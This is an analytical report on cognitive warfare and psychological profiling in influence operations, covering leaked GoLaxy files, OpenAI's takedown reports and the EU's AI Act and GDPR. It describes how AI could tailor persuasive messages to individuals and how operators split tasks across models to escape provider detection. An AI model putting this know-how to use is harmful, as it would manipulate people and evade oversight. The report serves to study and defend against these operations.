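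In *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the independent researcher Robert Green takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that profiling people from their personal data is what distinguishes cognitive warfare from propaganda, because it allows a different message for each person. He cites Chinese thefts of records from the US government's personnel office, the health insurer Anthem, the credit agency Equifax and the hotel company Marriott.

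Those thefts are good evidence that China collected data, but they don't establish that anyone used the records to tailor messages. An intelligence service could also use them to identify spies or find people to recruit. Even if someone did tailor messages, the persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that the gain may have been small. Green's definition would also exclude the Salisbury campaign, which other writers treat as a clear case.

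In the foreword to his report, the Chief Scientist, Steen Søndergaard, calls for investment in the ability to "defend against and conduct" cognitive warfare, but the main text describes the studies as taking "a purely defensive posture". These statements can both be true, because the foreword is about what the alliance may need and the main text describes what its researchers have done.

However, defensive research can easily serve an attacker. A study of which false messages confuse a headquarters could help officers resist such messages or help someone write more effective ones. The report's own model of the relevant sciences is meant for examining the problem from both sides. Outsiders can't check how defensive the work is because 14 of the 20 studies are not public. The title of one current study, "NATO Full Spectrum Cognitive Warfare", doesn't show whether its purpose is defensive.

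### Target audience analysis

PsyOps units already study the people they want to influence, using a procedure called target audience analysis. Published US Army manuals set it out as a series of questions: whether the audience could do what the commander wants, what conditions its members live under and what they need or fear as a result, how open they are to persuasion on this subject, which channels reach them, and what would later count as a sign that the messages had worked.

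Planners usually analyze groups whose members have something in common, such as the conscripts in one brigade or the shopkeepers of one town. The US definition of a target audience also allows for a single person, and planners have long studied important individuals. Jeremiah Lumbaca, a retired special forces officer, proposed using AI to profile enemy commanders. In Small Wars Journal's *What Teaching Cognitive Warfare Taught Me About Cognitive Warfare* (2026), he recalls experienced PsyOps staff telling him that they had done versions of this for decades, less precisely and on a smaller scale.

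Machine inference could change the procedure at several points. Analysts could estimate a group's worries from its posts when they can't interview or survey its members. They could sort members by apparent openness to a message instead of treating the group as uniform. They could also stop addressing the group and write to each person separately. Lumbaca argues that AI could produce thousands of individually tailored messages at once, which he says no PsyOps unit can currently do with the same precision. He concedes that nobody has tested this in operations, and that doing so would require authorities and approvals that don't exist. Approving audiences and messages would become difficult if every recipient were a separate audience.

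Judging by the evidence on their accuracy, current models are better suited to the old task of assessing groups than to the new one of assessing individuals. Suppose a model's estimates of a trait correlate at 0.3 with the true scores, and the model is unbiased for the group. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, the typical error for one person is √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95 standard deviations, which is hardly better than assuming everyone is average. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average for 400 people is 0.95/√400, or about 0.05 standard deviations.

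Shared errors remain, as they do when averaging across models. A model that classifies a regional dialect as anger will be wrong in the same direction about all 400 speakers. The conscripts who post online may also differ from those who don't. An analyst would still need some independent evidence about the group, such as a survey or interviews with prisoners.

### The definition the Pentagon owed Congress

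American doctrine covers information in detail but includes little on protecting soldiers' thinking. In *Building the Mental Golden Dome*, US Air Force colonel Davitch (2026) examines the main joint manuals on operations and information and finds that they deal mostly with influencing others. The information manual, published in 2022, has a brief sidebar on how emotion and bias affect perception but no detailed procedure for protecting troops from hostile influence.

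In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee complained that officials kept confusing information warfare, information operations, cyberwarfare, cognitive warfare and influence operations. It directed the Pentagon to produce a report that defined cognitive warfare, related it to existing doctrine and assessed which organisations were responsible for it. According to a *Washington Times* story republished by Station HYPO, the report would be due before 31 March 2026 if the final legislation included the requirement.

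Green and several other writers describe the order as part of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act. Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026), which proposes an answer to the order, also attributes it to the act but cites the committee's report for the details. An order that appears only in a committee report doesn't have the force of law, although departments usually follow it.

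The order produced no public definition by the deadline, and Green reported in September that there was still none. The Pentagon may have sent Congress something it hasn't published. The Senate's defence bill for the following year, as listed by BillSponsor, includes a section on another report, about emerging technology and cognitive warfare.

New projects have begun despite the lack of a definition. In April 2026 The Washington Times reported that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office was launching a cognitive warfare initiative. Sam Gray, the office's chief technology officer for autonomy and AI, said the aim was to disrupt an adversary's thinking and influence their perceptions and actions. This shows the office's ambition but doesn't show that it has a working system. NATO has a similar gap between plans and resources. Krewson and Clarke say the alliance has agreed on the strategic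 communications capabilities it needs, but its members have not committed to providing most of them.

### Chinese and Russian ideas

Chinese military authors have written about a "cognitive domain" since 2002, and much more often since 2014. Hoffman quotes many of them in translation. Major General He Fuchu predicted in 2017 that the human brain would become "a new combat space". Three other analysts describe cognitive domain operations as exploiting fear, anxiety and suspicion to weaken an enemy's will to fight and make it more hesitant in its decisions. Another author wants to combine such methods with physical attacks on command centres and early-warning systems.

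These are arguments by individual officers and researchers, and Hoffman finds them as varied as Western writing on influence operations. The "Three Warfares" of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have firmer official standing. They are public opinion warfare, to build support at home and abroad; psychological warfare, to demoralise enemy soldiers and civilians; and legal warfare, which uses domestic and international law to win international support.

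The passages Hoffman translates contain little about profiling individuals. Researchers from China's psychological warfare unit call for faster work on synthetic voices, propaganda timed for social media, and big-data analysis of trends in internet users' sentiment, which is machine inference about a population. Hoffman also sees an interest in influencing important decision-makers, though the leaked GoLaxy files discussed in the next section are more direct evidence about named people.

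China's activity against Taiwan is easier to document than its effects. *Defining Cognitive Warfare* cites Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which detected more than 45,000 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 in 2024. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the number of accounts doesn't show whether anyone believed them. Hoffman reports that Taiwanese research found China's efforts not very effective, despite continued pressure.

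Russian writers seldom use the term "cognitive warfare". The closest Russian idea is reflexive control, which means giving opponents reasons to voluntarily make a decision that harms them. For example, if a general is especially afraid of encirclement, his enemy might fake the radio traffic of a second force approaching from behind so that he abandons a position he could have held. Armies have long used such tricks, and the law of armed conflict permits many of them.

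This depends much more on knowledge of the target than the Salisbury campaign did. The false evidence has to suit how this general interprets information, what he fears and what he has been trained to do. But it doesn't have to change his opinion of the war or of his enemy, so the experiments on political persuasion are a poor guide to whether the trick would work.

Studies that compare personality estimates with questionnaire results are not much better as a guide, and a serving general may not provide the diaries or posts those studies use. His past decisions, speeches and writings might reveal more, but researchers would need to test separately how accurately a model predicts battlefield decisions from them.

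A wrong prediction could also be dangerous. Lumbaca describes a senior special operations officer's objection that overloading a commander's mind doesn't control what happens next. The commander might freeze, hand over command to a subordinate who reacts differently, or escalate.

According to Hoffman, "perception management" has since replaced reflexive control in Russian discussions. Other Russian authors developed the idea of "new generation warfare", in which information and psychological campaigns play a leading role alongside military force. Hoffman also quotes an adviser to President Putin boasting that Russia "interferes in your brains". Like Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch, this boast is poor evidence that such methods work.

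### Is it a useful concept?

Some critics think the term "cognitive warfare" makes old practices look new. In *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test*, a reply to Hoffman, Armstrong (2025) argues that Americans were already familiar with this kind of non-military aggression at the start of the Cold War. The Chief Scientist's report also calls cognitive warfare "not new", quoting the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, but says that digital technology has greatly extended its reach.

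Defenders of the concept answer that it covers more than PsyOps. *Cognitive Warfare 2026* (Giordano, 2026) includes effects on the nervous system and on trust within a society, as well as on beliefs. Giordano warns that AI could divide populations into small segments for psychological targeting and adjust narratives in real time. He worked on NATO's early studies and wants the research to produce operational capabilities.

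A common argument for treating cognitive warfare as new is that it changes how people think, while PsyOps changes what they think. Du Cluzel drew this distinction, and Hoffman questions whether it is valid or useful. Lumbaca supports it by noting that repeated experience alters the brain. But all learning alters the brain, including what people learn from reading a newspaper every day, so this doesn't by itself show that cognitive warfare is a new kind of warfare. Lumbaca also concedes that studies of social media and adolescent brains don't show that anyone could deliberately impair an enemy commander's reasoning. He considers the case for defence strong but the case for attack unproven.

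Deppe and Schaal object that NATO's exploratory concept covers too much. ComplexDiscovery's trade article *Invisible by design* summarises their criticism as "conceptual stretching". In its summary, the concept overlaps with hybrid threats, foreign information manipulation and traditional information warfare, which makes it hard to study empirically. A researcher studying whether cognitive warfare is increasing, for instance, would first have to decide which of those activities to count. The approved concept defines the term as a fight for superiority, which does not make that decision easier.

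*Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare* (Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor, 2026), a paper from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, offers an answer to that criticism. As ComplexDiscovery describes the paper's model, cognitive warfare attacks five things that hold an institution together: its standards of truth, its ranking of values, its sense of who belongs, its trust in leaders and procedures, and its shared picture of the future. Damage to one can spread to the others, until the institution's parts still function but no longer work together.

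This gives the concept a narrower target that has little to do with personality. But Korobeynikov and colleagues also hold that such attacks are invisible by nature, because people experience the new doubts or values as their own thinking. People also come to doubt institutions for good reasons, such as a scandal or a lost war. Without a way to tell these doubts from those caused by an attack, investigators could mistake honest disagreement for enemy action. The Tallinn researchers acknowledge that their model is at an early stage and has no measures yet.

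*Defining Cognitive Warfare* proposes judging an operation by whether an opponent's decisions get worse, which is easier to measure. Measures include how long decisions take, how often people reverse them and how quickly an organisation recovers. By this standard, an operation can succeed without changing anyone's attitudes, for example by flooding a headquarters with conflicting reports.

Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer who has written army concepts on information, doubts that such measures would work in war. In *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* (Irregular Warfare Initiative), he argues that too many things slow a commander down for anyone to attribute a delay to one operation, and that nobody can observe what the commander would otherwise have decided. He expects this measurement problem to cause political trouble as well. Congress cut the budget for military information operations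 by 74% between 2009 and 2015, partly because it had difficulty tracking the spending, and Americans tend to dislike government disinformation. Livieratos concludes that supporters of such operations may never be able to measure how well they work, though he doesn't conclude that the operations are useless.

Krewson and Clarke accept that the evidence that any kind of influence operation works is thin. They reply that it is enough to make an adversary's operations harder and more expensive, and that changing minds on a large scale shouldn't be the goal. This is a more modest aim, but someone would still have to show that the influence operation caused the adversary's difficulties.

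Exercises could provide some of the missing evidence. Davitch suggests feeding false information to units in training and checking whether they detect it, weigh it correctly and still issue the right order in time. If the organisers chose at random which headquarters received the false reports, they could measure the effect on the speed of decisions and the number of errors. Comparing generic false reports with ones tailored to each commander would also show whether psychological profiles made the reports more effective, at least when the attackers have good information about the commanders.

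## Influence operations known to have profiled individuals

Public knowledge of profiling in influence operations comes mostly from leaked company documents and from the reports AI companies publish when they ban accounts. News stories based on these sources often fail to distinguish four claims that each need separate evidence: that an operator collected data on individuals, inferred something psychological about them, used the inferences to tailor messages, and changed people's minds.

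### What would prove each claim

Collection is the easiest to prove. The database itself or records of people using it would be enough evidence, but a brochure advertising a database would not.

To prove that an operation made inferences about people, an investigator would have to find labels or scores that those people had not supplied themselves. A file that rates a councillor as anxious because of her posts contains an inference, whether or not the rating is accurate, while a file that only lists her church is a record.

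Messages that differed according to the psychological labels assigned to recipients would prove tailoring. For example, logs might show that people rated as anxious received one version and everyone else received another. Writing in the style of a particular forum isn't proof, because propagandists can do that without knowing anything about any individual member.

Showing that an influence operation changed minds would take a randomised comparison, and nobody has published one for any of the cases below. Cambridge Analytica's ads would have needed the same test. Views, shares and newspaper stories measure only reach.

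### GoLaxy's files

GoLaxy is a Beijing data company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a Vanderbilt University researcher, a link to 399 pages of the company's internal papers, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein and Benson published the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents* and described a company that "harvests data, builds precision profiles, and deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale".

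The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) first reported the story that August. An unhappy employee appears to have leaked the papers. Former American officials told the newspaper that US spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. This is good evidence for the client list, but it doesn't show that the profiles existed in the form the company described.

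GoLaxy denied building a bot network, doing psychological profiling, or doing any work on elections. It said its products relied mainly on open data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". It also began removing references to its national security work from its website. The denial about elections is hard to believe because the archive contains a report on Taiwanese public opinion that carries GoLaxy's name and is dated 1 December 2023, about six weeks before Taiwan's presidential election.

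Accounts differ on which members of Congress GoLaxy profiled. The New York Times reported that the company had profiles of 117 current and former members, more than 2,000 other political and public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. It said all the listed members were Republicans, but that GoLaxy had probably collected data on Democrats too. The Record also describes the 117 as Republicans, but a June article in the Taipei Times (2026) refers to all sitting members of Congress.

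A misreading may explain the discrepancy. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, describes a US election dashboard with data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to early 2023. The figure "117" may therefore have started as the number of that Congress rather than a count of people. If so, the data covered both parties. The archive's searchable text contains no list of members, but many of its other pages are images, so a text search can't confirm or rule this out.

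The data on Taiwan are more extensive. A March article in the Taipei Times (2026) lists detailed files on 170 politicians, about 5,000 important social media accounts identified as targets, and about 23 million household registration records. The table shows what several kinds of profile contain.

| Document | Whose profile | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a user-profiling system | Hong Kong Twitter users | Gender, age, occupation, location, education |
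| Design for a group-analysis system | Social media accounts of interest | Name, gender, birthday, email, location, followers, activity, topics |
| Requirements for a monitoring system, March 2024 | Public figures | Biography, family and social ties, topics and tone of statements, hours online |
| Taiwan database | 170 politicians | Party, jobs, birthplace, residence, education, religion |
| Slides on managing fake accounts | Invented people | Nationality, language, interests, social role, political leaning |

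None of these lists includes a personality trait. The closest item is the tone of a public figure's statements, which is a poor guide to what the speaker feels. The one list with an explicit field for political leaning describes GoLaxy's fake personas, not the people they target.

GoLaxy's staff wanted to profile 200,000 of the roughly 750,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong. They had found more than 170,000 probable Hong Kong users by estimating where accounts were based. A script for a presentation to senior academy officials claims that the company could also describe a person's political leaning and opinions.

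One project for Taiwan was to collect at least 50,000 news articles and sort the people in them into "hardliner", "friendly", "swing" and "objective" groups of at least 1,000 people each. This quota is a reason to doubt the labels, because staff who had found only 600 real swing figures would have had an incentive to mislabel 400 others.

The files describe psychological analysis mainly as an ambition. The script lists "group psychological profiling" among the abilities GoLaxy had in a preliminary form, and a research proposal includes analyzing psychological weaknesses. The proposal also credits Cambridge Analytica with helping to elect Donald Trump, so its writers apparently accepted that firm's reputation uncritically.

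### Sales claims and evidence of use

The Record describes fake people built for a single target and run with DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The presentation script can't be evidence of that, because it describes Hong Kong's 2020 security law as recent and so predates both DeepSeek and ChatGPT. The company's website mentioned DeepSeek only later.

According to the script, there were several hundred humanlike bot accounts, but the work was the first step of a long march and the system fell short of what the state needed. A related speech includes the claim that the system had produced "certain political effects in relevant state departments", which sounds more like a reference to impressing customers than to persuading the public.

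Evidence from outside the company suggests a modest operation. Doublethink Lab identified four social media accounts that it was confident GoLaxy ran. GoLaxy engineers were followers or friends of two of them. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a report for the German Marshall Fund, Ohlberg (2026) notes that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns.

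The files do show GoLaxy choosing whom to address. During the dispute over the security law and a planned visit to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, GoLaxy said it had picked out more than 3,000 main participants and 100 opinion leaders from the accounts it monitored. It chose them for their part in the argument, which doesn't require estimating their psychology.

Its messaging advice was about groups. The December 2023 report analyses 634,448 posts and interactions by political camp, and recommends using online commenters to counter the ruling party's charge that the opposition was selling out Taiwan. Another project would have used at least 100 invented characters to simulate the preferences and speech of target audiences. Neither is an example of tailoring a message to one person's profile.

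There is also no good evidence that GoLaxy changed people's minds. During the pandemic it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, but public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon that policy. Taiwan's ruling party stayed in power in 2024, though in a weaker position, and former officials and experts gave The New York Times conflicting accounts of whether GoLaxy's effort had worked. Former officials also said the US had seen no sign of GoLaxy running influence operations in the country.

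### The market for contractors

GoLaxy belongs to a large Chinese industry that monitors public opinion for a fee. Ohlberg traces the industry's growth to a 2016 directive that made government bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to trouble online. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices now buy software that tracks what people post about them, and many suppliers also sell tools for managing teams of commenters. No single company dominates, and some firms have expanded to Western platforms.

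GoLaxy's files contain a lot about topics, tone and influence but little about personality. This may be because clients don't need personality data. A hospital that fears a scandal, for example, needs to know what people are complaining about and which of them have large followings, but has little use for their neuroticism scores.

Competition also encourages companies to exaggerate. GoLaxy's 2020 sales plan set a target of 42 million yuan for its security department and assigned more than half of that to three salespeople the company had not yet hired. According to Ohlberg, GoLaxy also struggled to create fake people on Facebook and was short of money. Most systems across the industry still depend on human operators.

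Military and intelligence agencies seem more likely than hospitals to want profiles of individuals. GoLaxy's listed clients include a People's Liberation Army unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. But these agencies rarely publish what they buy, so this part of the market is the hardest to study.

Another Chinese contractor, Geedge Networks, came closer to predicting individual behaviour, though its aim was to stop dissent early rather than to persuade people. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, analysed leaked files from the company, which sells internet censorship systems. Its researchers explored using language models to build behavioural profiles of people considered "harmful" from their movements, contacts and browsing, and to predict what they would do next. By 2024 a shortage of advanced chips had pushed the researchers towards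 simpler methods. Benson and Goldstein say the system's capabilities are unclear.

### What AI companies have caught

OpenAI has reported on the misuse of its models since 2024. Most of the influence operations it describes used ChatGPT to produce content, create fake personas or do office work. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to write posts and comments, and then to write performance reviews of that work for their bosses.

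Published accounts of the two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describe forged documents, planted articles and internal reports, but no attempt to infer readers' psychology. Russian operators ran a bogus research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), local employees apparently did the centre's research in good faith, and much of what it published was their own work. The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

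NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach a wider audience than those spread through fake accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, higher than any it had disrupted before. The rating describes the operation's impact but doesn't measure how many readers changed their minds. Still, it suggests that a trusted outlet can help an operation more than knowledge of its readers can.

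OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as immigrants to encourage an influencer who was criticising the United States. OpenAI thought the tactic was new. The operators had clearly chosen a particular person, but they could have done so from the influencer's public posts, without a psychological profile.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the other case. A user who appeared to have links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about "cyber special operations", which involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The operations also used locally run Chinese models for tasks that included monitoring and profiling targets. This is the clearest reference to profiling in these reports, but the contents of the profiles are not public. They may have been files on critics to harass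 rather than estimates of what would persuade someone. ChatGPT refused the same user's request for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

### Other countries and firms

Commercial operators also work from democracies. In 2024 The Decoder reported that OpenAI had disrupted five operations, including one run by the Israeli company STOIC, and that none had reached many people. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* lists a network in the Philippines that generated political comments for Facebook and TikTok. Both cases involved producing content, with no reported profiling.

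An earlier Chinese leak, from the hacking contractor I-Soon, included lists of targets. Michigan Public's *Leaked document trove shows a Chinese hacking scheme focused on harassing dissidents* (2024) reports that most of I-Soon's operations seemed to involve watching and harassing the Chinese government's critics.

The table applies the four tests to the main cases. Cambridge Analytica is still the best-documented example of personality inference for political targeting.

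| Case | Collected data on individuals | Inferred psychology or politics | Tailored messages to the inferences | Changed minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Yes | Yes, personality | Leaked papers suggest so | Not shown |
| GoLaxy | Yes | Political stance claimed, personality only an ambition | Plans for groups | Not shown |
| Geedge Networks | Yes | Behavioural prediction planned | Not the aim | Not the aim |
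| I-Soon | Yes | None reported | None reported | Not shown |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Yes, by the user's account | Profiling mentioned, content unknown | Unknown | Not shown |
| Campaign aimed at one influencer | Usernames | None reported | Aimed at one person's public views | Not shown |
| Russian and Iranian campaigns, October 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | Only reach measured |
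| STOIC | None reported | None reported | None reported | Little reach |

### How detection skews the record

Investigators can find the posts and articles that an influence operation publishes and trace them to their source, but a profile can sit on a private server without anyone outside knowing. The public record would therefore contain more cases of content production than of profiling even if operators did both equally often.

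AI companies also see only what people do with their own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different stages. Someone could profile targets with a Chinese model on a local computer and use ChatGPT only to improve the English. OpenAI would see the editing but would learn about the profiling only if the operator mentioned it, as the user with apparent links to Chinese law enforcement did.

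A lack of reported profiling is weak evidence that profiling is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 of 20 detected operations profile individuals, and investigators notice the profiling in one case out of ten. They would expect to report one case. They would also expect to report one if only one of the 20 operations profiled individuals and they always noticed profiling.

The range of countries is also skewed. OpenAI's reports cover groups that used its products and got caught, so careless operators are more likely to appear in them than careful ones. Democratic governments keep much of their own psychological work secret, and a company that profiles voters for ordinary political advertising may never count as an influence operation. The US government may also publish less about foreign campaigns, because the Trump administration has dismantled teams at the State Department, the FBI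 and the country's cybersecurity agency that used to warn the public about them.

Other biases make operations look more capable than they are. Leaked papers often include sales pitches, and operators used ChatGPT to write status reports for superiors they presumably wanted to please. In their reports, the Russian and Iranian operators said that news outlets had picked up their stories and that one story had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI could investigate claims like these because articles and public statements can be looked up. Outsiders would have almost no way to check an operator's claim that a psychological profile had made a message more convincing.

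## Legal limits on psychological inference and manipulation

A profiler makes an inference about a person, usually keeps it, and may then use it to influence them. A law can restrict any of these acts, but each restriction leaves gaps. Suppose a company infers from a woman's posts that she has lost her religious faith. If the law forbids only manipulation, the company can keep the inference on file, where a thief or a hostile government might find it. Forbidding the inference would protect her earlier, but a regulator is unlikely to notice an inference made on a private computer.

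### What the EU's AI Act bans

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, prohibits a short list of practices. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the list. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Two of the four most relevant bans depend on biometric data, meaning data from the technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural features, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm.

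| Practice | What the Act bans | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Social scoring | Rating people over time by their behaviour or personality, then treating them worse because of the score | Applies only if the treatment is in an unrelated setting, or is unjustified or disproportionate |
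| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Allows medical and safety uses |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Allows labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and some police uses |

The manipulation ban is the most relevant to psychological targeting. It doesn't require intent, and the guidelines list messages tailored to an individual's personal data or vulnerabilities as a possible example of manipulation. Under the guidelines, a company that openly analyses customers' emotions to support them better is using persuasion, while one that secretly infers emotions to offer higher-priced products when people are most likely to buy is using manipulation.

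Even secret manipulation is legal under this provision unless it is likely to cause significant harm. Under the guidelines, this mainly means physical, psychological, financial or economic harm, and wider harm to society may compound it. A voter who changes his mind after reading a covertly tailored message may suffer none of these harms.

Proving that the technique changed someone's decision is also difficult. An effect as small as the one personalisation had in the large British experiment might matter in a close election, but nobody could identify the voters whose minds it changed. The guidelines require only a plausible causal link, and they let authorities consider a specific individual when manipulation is highly personalised. Even so, a regulator would probably find it easier to act for one person whom a chatbot had talked into ruinous debt than for a million voters who were each influenced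 slightly.

A related ban covers systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which could include severe debt. Recent bereavement isn't listed, but under the guidelines the general manipulation ban can cover other weaknesses.

The social scoring ban could apply to some loyalty ratings. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because an AI system has rated years of her private posts as disloyal. Data from one part of her life has led to harm in another, which is what the ban describes. The ban covers both known and inferred characteristics, and it includes scores bought from another company. But using a score to choose which advertisement she sees is less clearly "unfavourable treatment".

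### Faces and words

The ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and education. A call centre may not use webcams or voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but the ban doesn't stop it from analysing the wording of their emails for anger. Nor does the ban stop it from analysing customers' voices. The workplace rule also covers job applicants.

The Act's drafters justified these rules partly by scientific doubts about emotion recognition and partly by the power employers and schools have over people. The second reason applies equally to text. A search of staff messages for hostility to a leader, like the one Reuters reported in the United States, would fall outside the ban even though people could lose their jobs because of it. In Europe, data protection and employment law would still apply.

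The ban on biometric categorisation has a similar gap. The guidelines' example of an illegal system infers social media users' politics from the faces in their photographs and sends them political messages. Inferring the same opinions from their posts is outside this ban, and so is classifying people by their clothes. The Danish model, which relied partly on shirt collars, would therefore be a difficult case. The guidelines also include systems that merely claim to detect a banned characteristic, so a product can be illegal even if it doesn't work.

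The EU AI Act bans biometric categorisation that infers certain characteristics, but personality isn't one of them, although the Act's introductory text mentions personality traits as something such categorisation might assign. A recruiter who scored personality from LinkedIn photographs would therefore not break this ban, but would face the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include requirements on data quality, transparency and human oversight. Emotion recognition outside work and education is also high-risk, and anyone who uses it must tell the people exposed to it.

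### What changed in 2026

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* reviewed the list of bans in May 2026. Several respondents to a consultation wanted to extend the emotion recognition ban to areas such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people. Those rules had not yet started to apply, so there could be little evidence either way. The Commission also decided that a proposed ban on AI-generated personas for political messaging did not meet the threshold for prohibition.

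An amending law later in 2026 left the four bans in place. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, it added prohibitions on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. These prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The law also postponed the high-risk rules, which are the main protection against emotion recognition in shops, advertising and border control. The Commission had proposed that the rules apply to such systems by 2 December 2027 at the latest.

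Enforcement has barely begun. The AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and a year later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. It says the bans became enforceable in August 2025, when the Act's provisions on penalties began to apply. The Commission instead gives August 2026, when the provisions on market surveillance began to apply. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

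### The exclusion for defence

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. If the contractor sells the same profiling system to a police force, the Act applies, because law enforcement is not excluded.

The Act excludes military AI because public international law is the more appropriate framework for it, according to *Recital 24* of the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. According to a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, other laws may limit the exclusion, and national security is hard to distinguish from public security. For example, a loyalty test for soldiers would probably be excluded, but one for all civil servants would be more open to challenge.

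### Inferred opinions as sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts making and holding inferences as well as using them. It gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

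The Court of Justice decided in 2022 that this protection extends to facts someone could deduce. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the court treated publishing the name as processing sensitive data. The reasoning applies equally to political opinions, which the same article of the GDPR protects, though the case did not concern them.

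European data protection authorities have applied this approach to political profiling. In *When Personal Becomes Profitable*, Bouchaud (2025) quotes their joint guidance that classifying a user's political beliefs counts as processing sensitive data, "regardless of whether the categorization is correct/true or not". Otherwise, the least accurate profilers would escape the law.

The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public". It covers someone who announces that she is a socialist, but probably not someone whose socialism a model deduces from her comments about rent and music. Personality traits and ordinary fears aren't on the sensitive list, though a company still needs a legal basis to record them. A file that labels someone as having an anxiety disorder would count as health data.

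These rules may change, because a Commission package from November 2025 would amend the GDPR and other laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, is stricter still. According to the Commission's guidelines, online political advertisers may not use profiling based on sensitive data, and may target people only with their explicit consent and with data collected from them. Cambridge Analytica's method of collecting data from app users' Facebook friends would break the second rule even if it were used only to infer a trait like extraversion, which isn't sensitive data. However, the regulation doesn't cover every private message about politics.

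### A test of enforcement on X

Bouchaud's study for AI Forensics, a European research group, helps show whether such rules work. Advertisers on X can include or exclude users based on keywords in their searches, their posts, or posts they have interacted with. X's policy forbids using keywords to target people by sensitive categories such as political affiliation. The EU's Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms to show ads based on profiling with sensitive data.

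Bouchaud examined ads that selected organisations ran between September 2023 and May 2025, and found that dozens of advertisers had used targeting terms such as the names of politicians, illnesses or drugs. AI Forensics' *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025), which summarises the findings, reports that the energy company TotalEnergies excluded users interested in Green politicians, and that Dell targeted users interested in specific medications.

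One of the advertisers was the European Commission, whose home affairs department ran ads on X in September 2023 promoting a proposed law that critics said would undermine encrypted messaging. The department excluded users associated with terms such as "Marine Le Pen", "AfD" and "Christian". X showed the ads about 2.2 million times in France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Slovenia. The privacy group Noyb complained on behalf of a user who had seen one, and in December 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor found the targeting illegal.

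Bouchaud chose the advertisers rather than sampling them, so the study doesn't show how common such targeting is. He also makes no claim about which ads were illegal. A keyword is a crude sign of belief, because both supporters and opponents write about Marine Le Pen. But the study shows that neither the law nor X's policy reliably kept such terms out of the system.

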